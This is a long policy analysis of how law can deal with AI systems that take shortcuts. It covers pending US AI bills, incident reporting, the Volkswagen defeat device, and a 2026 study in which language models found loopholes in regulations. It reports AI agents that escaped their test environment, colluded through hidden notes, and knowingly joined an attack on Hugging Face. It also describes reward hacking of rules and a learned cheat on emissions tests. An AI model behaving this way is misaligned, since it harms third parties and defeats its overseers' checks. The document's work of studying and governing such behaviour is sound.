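Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let developers challenge its decisions in court. The negotiators had published no text, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). A general duty of care would cover unlisted shortcuts better than a list of incidents, because a court could ask whether a careful developer would have searched for them.

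Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

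To meet the threshold, a risk must be foreseeable and imminent, must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The July attack involved the last two but fell far short of the required scale. The independent evaluators are more useful for addressing shortcuts because they would examine models that had not yet hurt anyone.

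The draft would also override certain state laws, including California's. If it overrode SB 53's requirement to report on internal use without replacing it, the government would know less than it does now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill that House members introduced in the summer (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*).

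The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no legal duties. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require an auditor. But no authority can penalise a company for breaking the accord. The closest thing to a sanction is consumer law. A company that advertised its compliance but hired no auditor might face a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

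### Can a report make the next shortcut foreseeable?

The main objection to all these laws is that a company can document a careful process and still miss the behaviour. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. OpenAI's record supports the objection, since its staff looked into the June scan and still let the run continue. More paperwork would probably not have changed that decision, but a rule to halt any run in which agents leave their environment might have.

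Defenders reply that regulators cannot write such rules until they know what goes wrong. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. Reports also affect liability, because a developer that has told a regulator how its agents left notes for one another can hardly claim that it did not foresee similar communication later.

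For other developers, the effect of an incident report depends on who can read it. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year. A rival that learns only that an incident involved the internal use of a model would have no reason to change how it isolates its tests, and its lawyers could truthfully say so. Confidential reports also add little to the accessible knowledge that limits the development-risk defence in Europe. OpenAI's public account of the attack, which no incident-reporting law clearly required, did more to make a second attack foreseeable than a confidential report to California would have.

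The Code handles this better, because signatories must consider any relevant information that the AI Office sends them when they list their risks. The office could warn every signatory about agents that use shared software services to communicate, without revealing which company had the problem. The Code may also already help claimants, because its list of tendencies has included collusion between AI systems since July 2025, a year before the attack, and OpenAI signed the Code. A claimant could cite this as evidence that careful developers had the danger in mind, though a long list of possible sources of risk does not show that anyone thought collusion likely.

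Reporting duties can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant may still obtain the facts behind the report and use them in court. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that reads fewer transcripts has fewer incidents to report. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to search for incidents. Among these laws, only the European rules for models with systemic risk, under the Code's interpretation, clearly contain both.

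## When the rule or the test becomes the target: Volkswagen and simulated regulations

A regulator that orders developers to search for shortcuts still has to check that they did, usually through a rule, a test or a report. A firm can try to pass the check instead of meeting the goal behind it. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, with ordinary software. An engine controller that learns could find the same trick without anyone at the company knowing, and a 2026 experiment suggests that language models can also find gaps in written regulations.

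### The Volkswagen case

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help to form harmful ozone. American law limits how much NOx a car may emit, and car makers show that they comply by running the car through a fixed driving pattern on rollers in a laboratory. In one common system for cleaning the exhaust, a trap collects the NOx and the engine injects extra diesel to clear it. Because that diesel does not drive the car, fuel economy and performance fall, according to AEI, an American think tank. An engine that cleans its exhaust only during the test is therefore more attractive to buyers.

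Volkswagen wrote software to cheat emissions tests. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure. The steering wheel was a useful signal because a car tested on rollers turns its wheels without anyone steering. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of vehicles at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, cars with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, and those with the larger engine up to nine times. The limit for the smaller cars was 0.07 grams per mile, so a car driven 12,000 miles a year could lawfully emit 840 grams. At 40 times the limit, it would emit nearly 34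 kilograms.

The official test could not reveal the cheat. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators found the software after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions in 2014 about emissions in ordinary driving. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims. It had already agreed to a much larger settlement over the smaller cars.

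The EPA had seen something similar in the 1990s. Makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. Their engines passed, but after some time on the open road the onboard computers switched to settings that saved fuel and polluted more. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that these trucks released more than a million excess tons of NOx, which may have contributed to over 4,100 premature deaths. The makers settled in 1998 for $83 million.

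### If a learning controller found the cheat

The emissions rules separately prohibit cheating on the test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* bans these devices in new cars. For heavy vehicles, the Code's *Definitions* describe a defeat device as a control component that makes the emissions system less effective in conditions reasonably expected in normal use. Exceptions include cases where the vehicle needs the component to avoid damage or an accident, or where the official test already substantially includes those conditions.

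A car maker could train a learning program to control its engines, giving it one point for each per cent of fuel saved and taking away 100 points if the car fails an emissions test. If running the NOx trap less often saves 4 per cent of fuel, and the maker tests emissions only on the laboratory cycle, the program can earn those 4 points everywhere else without penalty. It only has to learn one group of settings for when the steering wheel is still, as in the laboratory test, and another for when it moves.

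The security expert Bruce Schneier described such a case before any was known. In *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), he pointed out that a human engineer could not design this cheat "without understanding that [they] were cheating", whereas an AI could. He added in a talk, reported in *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* on Schneier on Security, that the company might celebrate its excellent new engine without realising it was a fraud.

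The ban on defeat devices would still catch most of this, because it mainly concerns what a component does. Under the regulation for cars, once the EPA designates a design for investigation, the manufacturer must satisfy the agency that the design contains no strategy that unnecessarily weakens emission control in normal driving. It must also hand over its calibrations and onboard algorithms on request. A manufacturer that could not explain its own neural network would have trouble satisfying the agency. If a car's carbon monoxide emissions in cool weather exceed the limit for freezing weather, the EPA treats the car as having a defeat device without further investigation.

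The maker still has one argument, based on the wording of the rules. In the motorcycle version, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), a defeat device senses some parameter "for the purpose of" changing how the emission controls operate. The rules for cars and trucks define the underlying component in much the same words. A maker could claim that only people have purposes and that nobody at the company had this one. A court would more likely ask what the component does, since a valve's purpose can be described without knowing who designed it, but the argument is open.

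Criminal charges would be much harder to bring over a learned cheat. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction, which, like computer crimes, require someone who knew about the wrongdoing. The regulator would also have no employee or email to lead it to the cheat, so it would have to detect it by measuring emissions.

### Testing on the road

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced plans to screen for defeat devices. Under its regulation, the agency can now test any car in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet. Since 2017, the European Union has required new models to pass a test on public roads with portable measuring equipment.

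Random checks during training can also teach a learning controller not to cheat. Suppose the maker measures emissions on one in 20 simulated road trips, without any signal that the program could detect, and deducts 100 points when it finds cheating. The penalty for cheating then averages 5 points per trip, which exceeds the 4 points gained, so the program keeps the exhaust clean. If the maker checks only one trip in 50, the average penalty falls to 2 points, less than the 4 points gained. Deterring a more valuable shortcut therefore requires more frequent checks or a larger penalty. Random checks also stop deterring cheating if the program can tell which trips are measured, for instance because the measuring equipment makes the car heavier.

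Road tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests, so regulators allow a margin, and margins compound. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* criticised a proposed American rule for trucks that multiplied the laboratory limit by 1.5 and then allowed, for example, a further 10 per cent for measurement accuracy. A laboratory limit of 20 would become 33 on the road, and a learning controller would treat the higher figure as the limit.

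Coglianese and Nash conclude from both diesel cases that an outcome standard is only as good as the test that verifies it. Their longer study, *The Law of the Test* (2017), finds that the freedom firms have under such standards encourages them to invent ways of passing the test while defeating its aim. Firms can do this without cheating. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese recalls that American car makers once designed airbags to pass crash tests with dummies the size of an average man. The airbags protected many people but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents, so regulators required dummies of several sizes.

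This is a reason to improve tests and monitor more closely, not to abandon outcome standards. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than rules prescribing a design, because firms can choose the cheapest way to comply. Coglianese agrees that this flexibility is valuable, but only when the regulator can verify the result.

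### Can a language model find gaps in regulations?

Volkswagen beat a physical test, while Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, asked whether reinforcement learning could lead a language model to exploit loopholes in written rules. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations, such as an American rule on insider trading, and removed the amendments that had closed their loopholes. Another 20 contain a loophole that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those rules into invented worlds so that the model cannot rely on real names and places.

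The main model under training was Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A cycle of training worked as follows:

1. The model read the regulation, the scoring rules and any patches added so far, and wrote several plans for getting a high score. Nobody asked it to look for loopholes.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched each plan to a fixed list of possible actions, which Qwen could not see, and worked out the consequences and the score.
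3. A plan that broke a patch earned nothing. Any other plan earned between 0 and 1 point for its rank among the plans in its group, plus half a point, or a full point if it beat the best score so far.
4. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a new patch to close it and added the patch to the rules for the next cycle.

In an airline setting, for example, the model earned points for reaching a destination cheaply. Its plan included "hidden-city" ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover. The plan also included taking only hand luggage, because the airline would send checked bags on to the final city, and not linking these bookings to a frequent-flyer account, because the airline could penalise the account.

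Gemini compared the plans with the real or planted amendments. An amendment counted as rediscovered if at least one plan exploited the gap it closed. The table gives the average share of amendments rediscovered by the trained model and by three methods that used the same number of attempts without training the model.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
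| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Many attempts in one batch, no patches | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Prompts that another search method evolves | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Training produced the headline figure of 61.25 per cent for real regulations, but that was only 7.5 percentage points better than asking the untrained model many times, and training did not give the best result in either of the other columns. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a language model told to maximise a score will exploit a rule than that training creates the ability to do so. The model may have remembered some of the real loopholes, which had appeared in the news, on forums and in policy documents. It also did well in the invented worlds, which suggests that memory is not the whole explanation.

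Four other open models, trained in the same way, rediscovered between 46 and 52 per cent of the real amendments.

#### Safeguards and patches

Models often refused when the researchers asked them outright for loopholes, but almost never when asked to earn the highest score. When Qwen reviewed the loopholes it had found, it identified only 37 per cent of them as exploitative. Increasing the penalties in the scoring rules, up to 20 times their original size, delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. The researchers also tested several changes to the training method in three settings. The model rediscovered 70 per cent of the amendments on average without these changes, and 57 per cent with the most effective one, which made its plans less varied.

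In five settings, patching continued for 100 cycles instead of ten. Liu and colleagues conclude that new loopholes keep appearing as rules are patched, because many patches forbid the visible form of a trick but leave its mechanism alone. The drug patent rules, for instance, gained 58 constraints in response to 64 loopholes. But the paper's figures also support a more hopeful reading, since in four of the five settings none of the model's plans complied with the patched rules by the last cycle. Patches did eventually block this model in those settings, although they produced rules that few people would want to read, and some of the blocked plans still relied on the original trick.

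#### How far to trust the results

Gemini simulated the consequences, scored them and judged whether a plan matched an amendment, so a systematic error in one model could affect everything. The researchers checked its judgments against human ones on 100 pairs of plans and amendments, half of which Gemini had called matches. Two people agreed with each other on 83 pairs, a third settled the rest, and Gemini agreed with the final human answer on 93. Since guessing would give about 50 on such a sample, the standard measure of agreement is

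(0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86

which is high. A lawyer might be stricter, however. Gemini sometimes credited a plan that merely did what the amendment required, and it matched the single airline plan with nine of the ten amendments in that setting.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experiment does not show what they would cost a real institution or whether a real regulator would have stopped them. Liu and colleagues did not test the most advanced commercial models. They also did not test human review, formal checking of the rules or monitoring after release, and they warn against concluding that no defence can work.

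They suggest that regulators could use the method to find gaps in a draft before it becomes law. This seems sensible even with a model that finds only half the gaps, provided human experts check each suggestion. About one in eight of the distinct strategies the model found for real regulations matched no known amendment, and these could be new loopholes or mistakes.

### Governance misspecification

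In *The governance misspecification problem*, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI borrow a term from AI research for rules that fail in this way. They compare a law's purpose to what an AI system's developers want, and the law's text to the reward the developers specify. Legal rules rely on proxies because purposes are hard to enforce. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is much easier to apply than an instruction to drive safely. A rule is misspecified when its proxy stops serving its purpose.

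American export controls on supercomputers show how this happens. The controls were meant to stop other countries from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, so the government raised the threshold six times by the end of 2000, eventually to 85,000 million. By then, buyers could connect many cheap machines that fell below the threshold into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The threshold remained in force until 2006, although it had been a poor measure of the danger for nearly seven years.

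The same could happen to the computing thresholds in European and Californian AI law. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. If such trends continue, models below a fixed threshold will become more capable while firms reach the threshold more cheaply, so the rule will cover models that pose little danger and miss some dangerous ones. The amount of computing used to train a model also does not indicate how readily it takes shortcuts.

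The paper's drafting advice has four parts:

- Avoid proxies where a rule can pursue its purpose directly.
- Where a proxy is necessary, state that it is one and write the purpose into the text, ideally with an instruction that courts interpret every provision in its light.
- Require regular reviews of whether the proxy still works.
- Give the regulator a way to update it quickly.

More recent export controls are an example of fast updating. After the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of them to comply and sold the new versions there. A year later the Commerce Department extended the ban to the modified chips, with less than a week's notice.

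The first piece of advice is harder to follow than it looks. The paper offers the Sherman Act as a rule that pursues its purpose directly, but the Act requires an agreement, which is itself a proxy for harm to competition, as the pricing programs show. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has covered both too much and too little. Read literally, it criminalized using a work computer for private reasons, until the courts narrowed it, and it still fits the Hugging Face break-in badly. The paper also concedes that agencies often treat the reviews as a formality.

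### Three kinds of oversight compared

Rules about acts, standards for results and duties to manage risk all rely on proxies, but they fail in different ways when a system does something unexpected.

| | Rule-based | Outcome-based | Management-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must know in advance | The harmful act or design | The harmful result | Roughly where risks come from |
| Who first bears the cost of a surprise | The victims, if the firm obeyed the rules | The firm, if the measure registers the harm; otherwise the victims | The victims, until the firm finds and fixes the problem |
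| How a firm or system can game it | Do something slightly different | Pass the test and behave differently elsewhere | Produce thorough documents and search half-heartedly |
| What the regulator must be able to measure | Whether the act took place | The result in ordinary use | How good the firm's search is |

Drafters need the most foresight when they write a rule that lists specific acts, but such a rule is cheap to enforce and firms know what it covers. The ban on defeat devices shows that drafters can need less foresight if they describe an effect instead. The ban works because engineers can measure NOx and people agree on what counts as clean exhaust. Few harms from AI systems are as easy to measure, and Meta's Variance Reduction System shows how much work even a partial measure can take.

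Under an outcome standard, the firm is responsible when its software behaves unexpectedly, because it must reach the required result whatever the software learns. But if the measure doesn't capture the harm, the victims bear it, as the people who breathed the trucks' exhaust did.

Coglianese and Crum recommend management-based oversight for AI because it needs the least foresight from the regulator. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which suit a known road, and management-based oversight to a leash, which lets a dog explore as long as someone holds the other end. They think AI systems are too varied and change too fast for fixed rules.

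Jonas Schuett and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), though they divide the subject differently, between broad principles and specific rules. They recommend that governments start with principles for the most advanced AI systems, closely supervise how developers apply them and quickly build their own expertise, then add more specific rules as they learn. Their reasons are that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature and developers are best placed to improve those practices. They accept that principles are harder to enforce and leave firms less certain of their duties. If developers are good at finding ways to satisfy a principle with little effort, their expertise is also a reason against relying on principles.

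Critics of management-based oversight doubt that plans change behaviour. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair (2009), who studied coal mining in Australia, found that safety systems designed at headquarters achieved little at mines where workers distrusted the management. Lori Bennear (2007) found that American factories required by their states to plan how to reduce pollution cut their toxic releases more than factories in states without the requirement, but she could detect the effect for only about six years. Companies required to search for shortcuts in their AI systems may likewise find the easy ones and then let the search become routine.

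When a developer searches for shortcuts and finds none, it is hard to measure how good the search was. A regulator could borrow a method from software testing and hide some known shortcuts in the developer's test environment without revealing what they are. If it planted 20 and the developer found 14, the estimated detection rate would be 70 per cent, though with so few the true rate could lie between about 46 and 88 per cent. The estimate would apply only to shortcuts like those the regulator could think of, but the regulator would still learn more from it than from a well-written risk report.

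### Purpose clauses and anti-avoidance rules

Tax authorities have long experience with people who obey the words of a rule and defeat its purpose. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a woman had created a company, moved shares through it and dissolved it within days to pay less tax. Each step followed the statute, but the US Supreme Court refused her the tax advantage because the arrangement had no business purpose. Many countries now have general anti-avoidance rules that let tax authorities cancel the benefit of such schemes. Britain's rule, in force since 2013, applies to arrangements that one cannot reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, given the purpose of the tax provisions involved. An independent panel gives its opinion before the tax authority can use the rule.

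A purpose clause is milder than an anti-avoidance rule. It only guides how courts read ambiguous words, so it cannot override text that plainly says something else, whereas an anti-avoidance rule applies even when a scheme complies with every word. *The governance misspecification problem* finds little empirical evidence for or against purpose clauses, although courts have relied on them in some important cases.

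AI law could have a similar rule, under which a developer may not rely on a test result that its system obtained in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. This would cover the learning engine controller and the AI model whose estimated ability depends on whether the testers count its cheating runs. Liu and colleagues found that many patches did not address the mechanism of the trick, which suggests that a general rule might work better than a growing list of patches.

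Firms can object that such a rule denies them fair warning, because an official may later decide that something the text permits defeats the law's purpose. The usual example is the truck engines of the 1990s. Critics quoted by the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, protested that the EPA had approved the engines' electronic controls and that the engines met its standards exactly on its own tests. The makers denied using defeat devices, and because they settled, no court decided whether they had fair warning.

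The objection is weaker for shortcuts that a system learned by itself. A taxpayer who plans around the wording of the law can say that she relied on it, but a company that does not know what its engine controller is doing has not relied on anything. Because the company does not know about the shortcut, the rule can deter it only from failing to look for the shortcut, not from using it, and the company cannot ask for an official ruling in advance.

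Regulators could address the objection by separating correction from punishment. Under the British rule, the basic consequence is that the taxpayer pays the tax that the scheme avoided. Similarly, a regulator could withdraw a certificate or order a repair whenever a system has defeated the purpose of a test, whether or not the firm knew, and reserve fines for firms that knew or should have found out. An independent panel would give developers some protection from officials who read too much into a test's purpose, and other firms would gradually learn from its published opinions what is allowed. But the panel would also be slow, and an updated model can reach millions of users before the panel decides.

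### Building the law into the system

Anti-avoidance rules apply after someone has noticed the shortcut. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents from the start to obey a core set of laws and refuse instructions to break them. It also suggests that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights or treating them as persons. A court could then ask whether an agent had entered a computer without permission, as it would with a human intruder, instead of looking for an employee who had intended the intrusion. A company or a person would still have to pay the compensation.

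Their proposal would help most where the forbidden act is clear, as with hacking or spoofing. It would not lower petrol prices set by two programs that learn not to undercut each other, because that breaks no law. Ignorance of the law is not always the problem either. OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway. A developer would have to make legality outweigh the reward in training, which requires measuring legality and so adds another proxy. The models in SocioHack kept looking for gains within whatever the latest rules allowed, which suggests that an agent could scrupulously obey the text of the law and still be very good at exploiting it.

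O'Keefe and colleagues' agents would also need to know what the law is, but lawyers disagree about that, and laws conflict between countries. An agent that refused every doubtful act would be of little use, while one that refused only obvious crimes would still take many of the shortcuts that worry regulators.

A different approach is to put the check outside the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public register that ties every agent to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software evaluates whenever the agent acts. The responsible party could withdraw the agent's authority at any moment. The register would make it much easier to find out whom to sue. The paper leaves testing the scheme in practice as an open question. Checking acts one at a time may also miss a plan that becomes harmful only when an agent combines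 several permitted steps, as Liu and colleagues also point out. In a spoofing strategy, for example, every order looks like an ordinary offer to sell until the agent cancels it.
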